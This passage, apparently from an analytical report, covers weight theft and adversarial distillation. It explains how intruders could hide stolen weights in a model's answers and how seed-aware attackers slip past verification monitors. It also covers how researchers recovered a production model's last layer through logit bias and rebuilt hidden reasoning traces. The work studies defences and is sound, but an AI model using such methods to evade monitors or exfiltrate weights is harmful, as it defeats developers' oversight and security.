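The leading companies remain well short of that. Security reviews found that OpenAI and Anthropic lacked sufficient protection against sophisticated attempts to steal their weights, the Financial Times reported in December in *Anthropic and OpenAI systems vulnerable to Chinese state hackers* (2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*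 (2026) includes her remark and reports that Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its defences were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers. Anthropic said that no other leading developer had reached the necessary level either. OpenAI replied that it protects its models with many layers of defence, according to Newsit's Greek account of the story, *OpenAI και Anthropic*.

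As of December 2026, there is no publicly documented theft of a frontier model's weights from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The closest cases are leaks. RAND counts one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The lack of documented thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened, since a developer might not notice a theft or might choose not to disclose it.

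### Limits on outbound data

Weight files are large, so a developer can slow a thief down by limiting how much data leaves the machines that hold them. If the file has size $S$ and the machines can send out at most $R$ per day, copying it takes at least

$$\text{days} = \frac{S}{R}$$

A file of 2 terabytes, or 2,000 gigabytes, would take 200 days to leave at 10 gigabytes a day. At 1,000 gigabytes a day, it would take two. (A thief who settled for a slightly worse copy could round every weight to half as many digits and halve the time.)

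The limit has to apply to all the machines combined. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and takes one ten-thousandth of the weights from each. At SL4, RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit, because an intruder who controls the software could switch off a limit set in software.

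A strict limit on outgoing data is easy to apply to machines that only store weights. But the servers that run the model also hold a copy, and they have to send answers to customers. Rinberg and colleagues use the example of servers that send out one terabyte of text a day. A thief who could use all of that outflow would copy a one-terabyte model in a day. The limit can't go below what customers need, which may be why RAND's experts were so divided about it. Some considered limits extremely useful and easy to accommodate, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to normal service.

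### Checking the answers that leave

An intruder who controls those servers could hide the weights inside the model's ordinary answers. In the tea sentence, for example, "cup" could stand for 0 and "mug" for 1. Both words fit the sentence, so a filter that looks for strange text would find nothing.

Rinberg and colleagues propose a check that relies on how programs draw tokens. The draws look random but follow from a starting number called a seed, so anyone with the weights, the prompt and the seed can repeat the computation and should get the same answer. In their scheme, the developer logs the prompt, answer and seed of every exchange. A separate, isolated server reruns a random sample and flags any token it would not have produced. It can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once, which is more efficient than generating them one by one.

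The sample of messages that the developer checks can be small. One terabyte a day is about 500 million messages of two kilobytes each. If 1% of them carried stolen data, a sample of 100,000 messages, or 0.02% of the traffic, would include about a thousand of those.

Honest servers don't always reproduce each other's answers, however. Computer chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, which can change with the number of customers using the system. When "cup" and "mug" are almost tied after the random draw, the rounding can tip the choice either way. An attacker can hide information in these near-ties, but not much. If $A_t$ is the set of tokens that the checker would accept at position $t$, an answer that passes the check can carry at most

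$$\text{hidden bits} = \sum_t \log_2 |A_t|$$

A position can hide one bit if two tokens are acceptable there, and nothing if only one is. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens were close enough for the rounding to matter. If each of these had two acceptable values, a 500-token answer could hide about 10 bits.

Rinberg and colleagues calculated that an undetected attacker could use less than 0.5% of the outflow from Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion weights. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of one, and by then the developer might have caught the intruder or the model might have lost much of its value. The estimate assumes that the attacker has not compromised the checking server or the logs, cannot predict which answers the server will check, and has no other way to get the weights out, such as stealing a disk, which the scheme does not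 prevent.

False alarms are a serious problem. Rinberg and colleagues give the false-positive rate as below 1% in their abstract and as 0.01% in the main text. They let each developer decide how many suspicious tokens should raise an alarm. Even at the lower rate, a few hundred answers contain enough tokens to produce several false positives. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr tested the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first token in the most serious category. It raised an alarm in at least 98% of harmless streams of 250 answers, and it missed every attack by an intruder who didn't know the seed.

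Their own monitor combines weak evidence from many answers. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies the score after each answer by

$$1 + \lambda (A - q)$$

Here $A$ is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch that was not a close tie, and 0 otherwise. The number $q$ is a cautious estimate of how often harmless answers contain such a mismatch, and $\lambda$ determines how strongly the monitor reacts. With $q = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 2$, an answer with such a mismatch multiplies the score by 2.8, and an answer without one multiplies it by 0.8. If one harmless answer in ten contains one, the average factor is 1, so the score does not tend to grow. If half of all answers contain one, the score typically passes 200 after about 13 answers.

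The monitor runs seven versions of this calculation, each with a different definition of a close tie, and raises an alarm when their average reaches 200. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%, provided the traffic and servers stay like those used to set $q$.

In tests on four open models, the monitor caught every simulated attack by an intruder who did not know the seed, usually within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. An intruder who knows the seed is harder to catch because they can see where the close ties fall and alter only those tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, such an attacker could send about 0.03 bits per token for 250 answers without triggering the alarm. At that rate, sending a one-terabyte file would take more than 250 trillion tokens, while sending a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,400, or about 30 answers of the length in these tests.

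## What can be taken through an API

A customer who hasn't broken into the provider's systems receives only what the API returns. When providers and newspapers say that such a customer has taken a model's capabilities, they can mean at least six different things.

| What was taken | Measure | What someone needs to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts: prompts and the teacher's responses | Number of exchanges or tokens | The provider's logs |
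| Behaviour: the teacher's way of responding, mistakes included | Fidelity, the share of inputs on which student and teacher agree | Access to both models |
| Ability: success at some kind of task | Score on a test with known right answers | Access to the student |
| Parameters: numbers from the weight file | Numerical error between recovered and true values | The recovered numbers and the weights |
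| Hidden reasoning: traces the provider withholds | Overlap between recovered and true traces | Both sets of traces |
| Development time or money | Cost of the same result without the teacher, minus the actual cost | The rival's accounts, and an estimate of what it would otherwise have done |

A provider can usually count transcripts from its own logs, but that count doesn't measure how much text was taken. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic counted came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. For comparison, the report cites an estimate of 6.4 billion tokens for the whole dataset that DeepSeek used to fine-tune its R1 model on written examples.

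There were enough transcripts to matter, but their number doesn't show whether they answered one question repeatedly or many different ones. The Frontier Model Forum says a student model's abilities depend partly on the number of outputs and partly on the computing power available to train on them.

Token counts can also understate how much a rival has taken. CNAS describes rivals using a stronger model to clean their training data or grade another model's attempts at a task. A transcript in which the teacher marks a program "correct" contains almost no text to imitate, but thousands of such marks could guide a student's reinforcement learning.

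Some transcripts may contain the teacher's training data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that if a teacher reproduces proprietary examples, any student trained on its outputs is exposed to them. The developer could check for this by comparing the logged outputs with its training data.

### Accuracy and fidelity

Research on copying models through APIs began with models far simpler than today's. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) studied prediction services from companies such as Amazon and BigML. Logistic regression, a common type of model, multiplies each of its $d$ inputs by a number, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. Because the services returned that probability, $d+1$ queries were enough to recover all the numbers in the model. The researchers needed 41 queries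 on average, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. The number of queries didn't depend on how much data the owner had used to train the model.

"Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs" measures success by how often the copy and the original agree, and calls this "extraction accuracy". It adds in a footnote that a copy may predict the true answers better than the original does and still match the original badly.

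Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, gave the two goals separate names. If $f$ is the original model, $\hat f$ the copy and $y$ the right answer to input $x$, then

$$\text{fidelity} = \Pr[\hat f(x) = f(x)] \qquad \text{accuracy} = \Pr[\hat f(x) = y]$$

Suppose a teacher gets eight of ten yes-or-no questions right. A student that copies all ten answers has 100% fidelity and 80% accuracy. A student that gets all ten right has 100% accuracy but only 80% fidelity, because it doesn't reproduce the teacher's two mistakes.

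A company that wants a competing product mostly cares about accuracy, while fidelity matters more to someone who wants to test an attack on a copy before using it on the original. If the copy makes the same mistakes as the original, an attack that works on the copy will probably work on the original too.

A copy with perfect fidelity on every possible input is called functionally equivalent, but its weights can differ from the original's. In a ReLU network, for example, doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving those coming out doesn't change any answer, so a customer who sees only inputs and outputs can't tell which version the provider has.

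Functional equivalence can also be extremely hard to achieve. Jagielski and colleagues describe networks that give a non-zero output on only a tiny fraction of their inputs, which a copier has to find by trial and error. If each number in the input can take 256 values, as a pixel in an ordinary image can, copying a network only 12 neurons wide can require about four billion queries. They also proved that checking whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard in general, even for someone with both sets of weights. No one knows an efficient method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

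Low fidelity doesn't prove that a copier took little. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which copiers had all of the original's training data and settings, yet their best copy agreed with the original only 93.4% of the time.

Language models complicate the measure further because they sample their words at random. In the tea sentence, the teacher produces "cup" about 88% of the time and "mug" about 12%. Two independent draws match about 78% of the time, so even a perfect copy would seem to disagree with the teacher on more than a fifth of attempts. Longer answers can also mean the same thing while sharing few words.

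Accuracy and fidelity can move in opposite directions in language models too. *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026) compares several forms of on-policy distillation. The student with the highest success rate during training, 54%, agreed with its teacher least often, 57% of the time, compared with 63% to 78% for the control students. That student also used about three times as many teacher tokens as each control, so the experiment doesn't show that its training method was better.

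### Recovering the last layer

Parameters are the only item on the list whose loss a developer can measure exactly, because it can compare the recovered values with the true ones. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the whole last layer of two OpenAI models through the API, with OpenAI's permission.

The last layer is the multiplication that turns the list of numbers at the final position, called the hidden vector, into logits:

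$$z = W\,g(x)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the hidden vector for prompt $x$ and contains $h$ numbers, where $h$ is the model's hidden dimension. $W$ is a matrix with $h$ columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than $h$. In the smallest of Meta's original LLaMA models, for example, 4,096 hidden numbers determine 32,000 logits, so the logits can't vary freely.

Imagine a model with only three tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers, $a$ and $b$:

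$$\begin{aligned} z_{\text{cup}} &= a + 2b \\ z_{\text{mug}} &= a + b \\ z_{\text{bucket}} &= 2a - b \end{aligned}$$

For the tea sentence, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 2, which gives logits of 5 for "cup", 3 for "mug" and 0 for "bucket". Other prompts may give different logits, but the logit for "bucket" is always five times the logit for "mug" minus three times the logit for "cup". A customer who compares the logits for enough prompts can find that two of them determine the third, and infer that the hidden vector contains two numbers.

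The same idea works for a full-sized model. Put the logit vectors from $n$ prompts side by side as the columns of a matrix $Q$, and the corresponding hidden vectors side by side as the columns of $H$. Then

$$Q = WH \qquad \text{and} \qquad \operatorname{rank}(Q) \le h$$

The rank of $Q$ is the smallest number of its columns from which all the others can be made by scaling and adding. With at least $h$ sufficiently varied prompts, the rank normally equals $h$, and further prompts don't raise it. Rounding errors obscure the exact rank, so the researchers looked for a sharp drop in the singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes to $Q$. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. On GPT-2 Small it came at 757 rather than the official 768, and they found the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

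Splitting $Q$ into its independent directions also yields the last layer itself, up to an unknown linear transformation. For any invertible matrix $G$,

$$W\,g(x) = (WG)\,(G^{-1}g(x))$$

so $WG$ explains the logits just as well as $W$. In the three-token model, doubling every number in $W$ and halving $a$ and $b$ would leave the logits unchanged. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains how to reduce this uncertainty. The model's final normalisation puts the hidden vectors on a sphere, so the logits lie on an ellipsoid, and fitting its shape leaves only an unknown rotation or reflection.

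No commercial API known to Carlini and colleagues returned complete logits. They reconstructed them by combining the few log probabilities that OpenAI's API did return with logit bias, a setting that lets customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Their costs were low:

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
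| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The researchers recovered the full last layer only for ada and babbage. After they aligned their matrices with the real ones, the typical error per weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, compared with about 0.02 for random weights in their tests on open models.

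The researchers told the affected providers before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. The researchers suggested, among other defenses, removing logit bias, refusing requests that combine it with log probabilities, and adding noise to the logits.

The last layer reveals almost nothing about a model's abilities. It contains about 2% of the weights in the smallest LLaMA (about 131 million of roughly 7 billion) and about 0.4% in the largest. More importantly, it only converts the hidden vector into scores for words. If the model is translating Welsh, the earlier layers do most of the translating before the last layer runs. Someone who has only the last layer can't compute the hidden vector for a new prompt, so they can't run the model.

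The hidden dimension gives a clue to the model's total size. But Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences from learning the layer, and no obvious way to extend the method to the earlier layers, which are not linear. A developer could therefore know very precisely what had been taken and have lost very little. A rival may gain a useful ability from the model's text without recovering any weights.

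### Recovered reasoning

Recovered hidden reasoning can also be compared with the original trace, if the developer can still obtain it. If someone recovers 800 tokens of a 1,000-token trace word for word, the overlap is 80%. The number of attempts is a much poorer measure of how much was taken. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI detected about 16,000 requests over two days in July 2026 that followed an extraction pattern, but that these requests were not necessarily successful.

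Traces are valuable because they can contain information that the final answer leaves out, as OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains. But a student can also benefit from reasoning that isn't the teacher's. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) describes a model that writes plausible reasoning for a given answer. The researchers applied it to answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna without seeing Luna's hidden traces. A student trained on the answers and the reconstructed reasoning scored higher than one trained on the answers alone, by 8.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 6.4 points on the harder MATH-500.

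The reconstructed reasoning may have had little in common with what Luna generated. So the degree of overlap alone doesn't show whether a rival's reasoning data is useful or how much a student learned from it.

### Counterfactual uplift

A test score shows how well a student performs now, but part of that performance would have been there anyway. Counterfactual uplift is the part that depended on access to the teacher:

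$$\text{uplift} = S_{\text{teacher's data}} - S_{\text{best alternative}}$$

$S_{\text{teacher's data}}$ is the student's score after training on the teacher's outputs. $S_{\text{best alternative}}$ is the score the same student would have got with the best other data available, given the same time and budget.

Take an invented example. A rival's student scores 40 on a programming test before any further training. Training on data from an open model would bring it to 55. Training on a closed model's outputs brings it to 62, and the closed model itself scores 80. A common way to describe the result is the share of the gap that the student closed:

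$$\frac{62 - 40}{80 - 40} = \frac{22}{40} = 55\%$$

The closed model's provider could say that the rival had recovered 55% of its lead. But the rival could have gained 15 of those 22 points from the open model, so the uplift is $62 - 55 = 7$ points. Both calculations are correct, but the 55% measures how quickly a student can approach its teacher, while the 7 points measure what blocking the rival would have achieved.

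The uplift depends on the alternatives available at the time. If a better open model came out and brought the student to 61, the uplift would fall to one point, even though the provider's transcripts hadn't changed. A seven-point uplift can also matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on whether it lets the student do something new.

Some experiments have found that the choice of teacher makes only a small difference to the student. In *Probing to Refine* (2026), students taught by the open Llama-3-70B typically came within 1–2% of students taught by Google's closed Gemini-1.5-Pro. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) reports that a model trained on its own outputs did as well in financial reasoning as one taught by a stronger Chinese model. That study comes from the company CTGT, which was presenting its own finance model. Neither result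 is much evidence about today's best closed models on difficult tasks, where open alternatives may be further behind.

Uplift is also the difference between two uncertain scores. If the invented programming test had 100 questions and the two students' results were independent, a 95% confidence interval around the 7 points would run from about −7 to 21. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) found a smaller difference between models trained with reference solutions and a control trained without them. The best version beat the control by 1.3 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 2.4, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing several versions.

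Researchers have to choose a comparison that fits their question. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) evaluates defences by dividing the score of a student trained on protected outputs by the score of one trained on unprotected outputs. In the invented example, a defence that cut the student's score from 62 to 55 would have a ratio of 0.89 and look weak, even though it had removed all the uplift.

OpenAI compared a student model that saw exact reasoning traces with one that saw only what customers normally see, including summaries of the reasoning. The difference between them measures only what the hidden traces add, and a rival's total gain from the API could be much larger. *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, a report in the Spanish newspaper OKDIARIO, says that after further training, the student with the exact traces was ahead only at the highest computing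 budget tested. The other student did better with less computing power, so the same data can help or hurt depending on how much computing power the student may use.

To measure directly how much distillation helped a real rival, someone would have to train the rival's model twice, once with the distilled data and once without it. CNAS notes that outside analysts have neither the starting model nor the rival's other data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A provider can train a substitute student model, but it still has to guess the rival's best alternative to the distilled data.

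Savings are the extra money and time it would have taken to reach the same result another way, whereas uplift is how much better the student became with the budget and deadline held fixed. If the rival in the example could have reached 62 by paying programmers $3 million over four months, but spent $500,000 and one month on distillation, it saved $2.5 million and three months. It might also have saved some of its own computing power, because the teacher's provider runs the machines that generate the data.

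### Hard cases

A student can beat its teacher, perhaps because it started with strengths the teacher lacked or because its owner threw out the teacher's wrong answers before training. In *Learning More by Training Less* (2026), even a teacher with only 1.7 billion weights brought gains of up to 14.4%. If the student in the example reached 85 while the teacher scored 80, it would have closed 112.5% of the gap, which makes no sense as a share of what the teacher had. Uplift still has a clear meaning in such cases, because it is calculated without the teacher's score.

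An AI company can also buy transcripts of a closed model without ever appearing in the provider's logs. Suppose a reseller gives its customers access to the model, saves their conversations and sells them to the company. The logged requests come from customers who really wanted the answers. If five companies buy the same million exchanges, the provider still counts one million, but five student models may improve. Each buyer's uplift is defined in the usual way, but it may be lower than for transcripts the buyer collected itself, because other people chose the prompts, many of which may be unrelated to the abilities the buyer wants.

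A student of a student can gain from the original teacher without training on any of its outputs. One company distils a closed model and publishes the result, and a second company distils the published model. CNAS warns that gains can spread through China's AI industry in this way. If the second company's student scores 58, but would have scored 54 had the first company never used the closed model, four of its points come from the closed model. If the published model's licence permits distillation, the second company's distillation is authorised and only the first company's is adversarial.

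Developers may train on a teacher's text by accident, because people post chatbot answers online and developers collect text from the web. The best alternative also includes this text, since any developer collecting web pages would find it. The uplift over ordinary web data is therefore zero, even if the student learned something from the teacher. A researcher could compare training with and without the teacher's text, but that would measure the text's effect on the student rather than the uplift, and would require finding all of the text. A definition based on permission alone would count this accidental training as adversarial distillation, which seems wrong when nobody set out to copy anything. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* avoids this problem by requiring "systematic and unauthorized use" of a model's outputs.

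Finally, a company might pass its customers' requests to a closed model and present the answers as its own model's work. Tests of this service would show perfect fidelity, apart from random variation, and a score of 80. The company's own model would still score 40, and the service would lose the closed model's ability as soon as the provider closed the account. The company would gain transcripts, and perhaps revenue and a better reputation, but without training there would be no distillation and no uplift in its model. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, of relaying almost 300,000 requests over ten days. Anthropic also says that Moonshot saved some of the conversations and trained on them, according to *В OpenAI заявляют, что прервали кампанию по дистилляции, связанную с Moonshot AI* (2026), a report in the Russian magazine Хакер.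 If so, the training may have improved Moonshot's own model, and that improvement would remain after Anthropic closed the accounts.

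## How much a model learns from another model's outputs

Outsiders cannot train a rival's model with and without the distilled data to compare the results, so most evidence on how much a student model learns from a teacher comes from smaller experiments in which researchers choose both models and the data. Experiments in 2023 suggested that students learn a teacher's style and little else. Students trained on reasoning traces have since improved much more, although a rival could have got some of those gains from an open model.

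### Imitating ChatGPT

In the months after ChatGPT's release, several groups fine-tuned small open models on its answers and reported that the models had nearly caught up with it. The developers of one, Vicuna, claimed that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether imitation worked that well. They gathered nearly 90,000 conversations and answers that people had posted online, and trained GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and two of Meta's LLaMA models (7 and 13 billion) on up to 150 million tokens of this text.

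About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal or better. But on tests with known right answers, which covered general knowledge, factual questions and programming, students trained on the conversations did no better than the original models and sometimes did worse. Adding more conversations didn't help.

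The researchers also tried a narrower dataset of 6,000 short questions and answers, which ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 31 on the test, and the students scored as follows.

| Student | Before imitation | After the broad conversations | After the 6,000 targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

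Training on targeted examples raised the larger student model's score by 7 points, from a starting point 11 points below ChatGPT. Training on a much larger set of general conversations lowered its score by 5 points.

The crowd workers had mostly been judging style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA did the same 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens of imitation data, the student did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% rate at which ChatGPT used a list again when it answered a second time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, a student explains a machine learning method with the same layout and confident tone as ChatGPT, but the explanation is completely wrong.

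Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning only helps it use that knowledge. Starting from a larger model improved the results far more than adding imitation data did. They advised open developers to build better base models, which have only been pretrained, rather than rely on imitation.

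That conclusion was reasonable for weak students trained on ChatGPT conversations in 2023. The researchers used only simple fine-tuning and acknowledged that a student might gain more if its owner used the teacher to guide reinforcement learning or chose the prompts more cleverly. Their targeted dataset showed that the choice of prompts mattered a great deal.

### What reasoning traces changed

A student model can copy the answer to a mathematics problem, but it can also learn a method that applies to other problems if it is given a reasoning trace.

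The best-known demonstration is *s1* (2025), by Muennighoff and colleagues. They collected 59,000 examples, kept 1,000, and fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on those questions and reasoning traces distilled from a Google model. According to *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), the thousand examples were enough for strong reasoning performance. Gudibande's student models had nearly ninety times as many examples but didn't improve on the general tests. The traces don't explain all of the difference, because the s1 student was also a newer and far more capable model before fine-tuning.

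The s1 model also attracted attention because its accuracy rose when it could reason for longer. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* found the same pattern in models with and without distillation. The pattern came mainly, and perhaps entirely, from the researchers cutting the reasoning off at a maximum length, so we can infer little from it about what the student learned from Google's model.

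The number of exchanges in a provider's logs is therefore a poor measure of how much a student model learned. A thousand well-chosen traces can improve a student more than a hundred thousand casual conversations. The logs also may not show the size of the training dataset, because if a company requests traces for 59,000 questions and discards all but 1,000, the provider's logs will still show 59,000 requests.

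### Distillation followed by reinforcement learning

Until recently, researchers tested student models straight after distillation. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that a capable company would then use reinforcement learning to improve the student further.

Researchers trained a range of small models on the same mathematics questions. Some learned by distillation, from the written solutions of a stronger teacher model, usually a version of Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights. Others had no teacher and learned only by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers. Reinforcement learning led to a higher average score on three mathematics tests than distillation in almost every case. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone, but the researchers lacked the computing power to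 try the combination on students with more than 3 billion weights.

Their explanation uses a measure called pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in $k$ attempts. If it solves the problem with probability $p$ each time and the attempts are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a student solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts. In 16 attempts, it has a 1.6% chance of finding a correct solution, so reinforcement learning will rarely have one to reward. If distillation raises the student's success rate to 5% per attempt, the chance in 16 attempts rises to 56%. The student still fails 19 out of 20 attempts, so a test straight after distillation would show hardly any progress on this problem, but reinforcement learning now has correct solutions to reward. In the experiments, distillation raised pass@k for large $k$ by more than reinforcement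 learning alone.

Testing a student model right after distillation can therefore understate how much it gained. It can also exaggerate the difference between two sets of distilled data, because the weaker student may catch up during later training. OpenAI found both effects to some extent in its experiment.

### OpenAI's comparison of exact traces and visible outputs

On 20 November 2026, OpenAI published results on how much its hidden reasoning traces add to the value of its models' outputs, particularly for cybersecurity. In the same post, it reported that attempts to extract those traces had become much less successful.

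Every training run started from the same pretrained student. The teacher worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks, which are harmless in themselves but use skills an attacker also needs. One student trained on the teacher's exact reasoning traces, and the other trained on what a customer normally sees: the final responses, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's interactions with tools. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary training on text, and then reinforcement learning.

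After the supervised fine-tuning, the student with the exact traces usually scored higher on cybersecurity tests. After reinforcement learning, according to OKDIARIO, it scored higher only at the largest inference budget tested, and the other student did better at lower budgets. (The inference budget is the computing power that a trained model may use on a task, so a larger one allows longer reasoning.) Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes a slightly broader advantage, which persisted "at higher inference budgets". Neither report gives the scores.

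One possible explanation is that the exact traces taught the student to reason at length. Long reasoning helps when the length limit allows it, but a student that reaches the limit partway through may not produce an answer. The student trained on summaries may have learned a shorter style that suits a tight limit.

OpenAI took the results to suggest that protecting the traces can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills, but the evidence for that is modest. The student with the traces had an advantage at the largest budget, which matters because a well-funded attacker would presumably use a large budget. However, this is a single point at the edge of what OpenAI tested, and it doesn't show whether the gap keeps growing at larger budgets. OpenAI also ran and reported the study itself, and it has a commercial reason to hide its models' reasoning. Still, it reported that the student with the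 traces fell behind at lower budgets, a result that a company looking only for support for its policy would probably have left out.

### Reconstructed traces

A provider that hides its model's reasoning hopes that the answers and summaries alone will make poor training data. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) tested this on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*. They had another model write full reasoning to fit GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries, then compared student models trained on the reconstructed reasoning with students trained on only the visible outputs.

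The students were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. MATH500 is a set of competition mathematics problems, and JEEBench covers physics and chemistry as well as mathematics. The last row of the table is for students trained on the traces of DeepSeek's R1, an open model whose reasoning is public. The reconstructions in the row above also relied on R1.

| Training data | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
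|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 28.3% | 42.1% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 6.3% |
| Its summaries and answers | 19.8% | 1.6% | 16.4% | 5.5% |
| Reconstructed traces and its answers | 76.0% | 43.7% | 52.4% | 19.9% |
| R1's own traces and answers | 72.2% | 43.7% | 59.6% | 23.8% |

Training on reconstructed traces beat training on the visible outputs by a wide margin in every column. For Qwen on JEEBench, reconstructed traces led to a score 42 points higher than summaries and answers did. Most of that gap exists because the summaries lowered Qwen's score from 28.3% to 1.6%. A rival who saw that drop would have discarded the trained model and gone back to the original. Compared with the original, the reconstructed traces raised Qwen's score by 15 points.

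R1's own traces brought Qwen to the same score, so the 15-point gain didn't depend on access to GPT-5.4 mini. On MATH500, Qwen scored 3.8 points higher with the reconstructed traces than with R1's, while Llama scored higher with R1's traces on both tests. This isn't surprising, since R1 performs about as well as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests (91.6% and 91.4%, respectively, on MATH500). A rival with R1 therefore had little reason to use GPT-5.4 mini's outputs.

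Zhang and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a far weaker relative of R1 in its place, to simulate a case where no good open model existed. Training on the reconstructed traces brought Qwen to 31.6% on JEEBench, while training on the weak model's own traces lowered its score to 19.7%. The closed model's outputs had therefore contributed something the weak model couldn't supply. The researchers expect the method to help most when the closed teacher is well ahead of the open alternatives. Providers worry about that case, but the experiment only roughly imitates it because it paired a weak open model with a small closed one.

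The gains were also limited to certain subjects. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, Qwen scored 28.9% both before and after training on the reconstructed traces, and Llama's score fell from 13.1% to 10.0%. The researchers suspect that the reconstructed reasoning was too much like mathematics to help with code.

The number of exchanges mattered here. Qwen scored 67.0% on MATH500 after training on 5,000 exchanges, which was worse than with no training, and 80.8% after 15,000. On JEEBench, 5,000 exchanges were enough to raise its score from 28.3% to 38.8%. Ten thousand exchanges cost only about $173.

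In a separate test, the researchers used R1 as the teacher and treated its traces as hidden, so that they could compare the reconstructions with the real traces. Qwen scored 36.3% on JEEBench after training on traces reconstructed with the weak model's help, and 43.7% after training on the real ones. On MATH500, the scores were nearly equal, at 71.8% and 72.2%. Some reconstructions made with R1's own help led to better scores than the real traces did. Real traces contain false starts and dead ends, which reasoning written to fit a known answer tends to leave out.

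Reinforcement learning narrows the difference further. Javaheri and colleagues report that after reinforcement learning, students trained on approximate traces improved about as much as students trained on full ones. The researchers used some outputs from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and a Gemini Flash model, and shared the results with the three providers before publishing. Their finding is consistent with OpenAI's finding at lower budgets but harder to reconcile with its finding at the largest one. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because one is on mathematics and the other on cybersecurity, and their students probably also differed in size.

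### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A student model can also learn something that a reader could not find in its training text. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love a certain animal and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a student on the lists. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes named the teacher's.

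They also proved a theorem that helps explain this when the teacher and the student start from the same weights. In a simplified example, one weight, $w$, determines both the model's next number, $2w$, and the strength of its preference for cats, $3w$. Teacher and student both start with $w = 1$. Training the teacher to prefer cats slightly more moves its $w$ to 1.1, which also changes its next number from 2 to 2.2. A student that learns to produce 2.2 must also move its $w$ to 1.1, which raises its preference for cats from 3 to 3.3.

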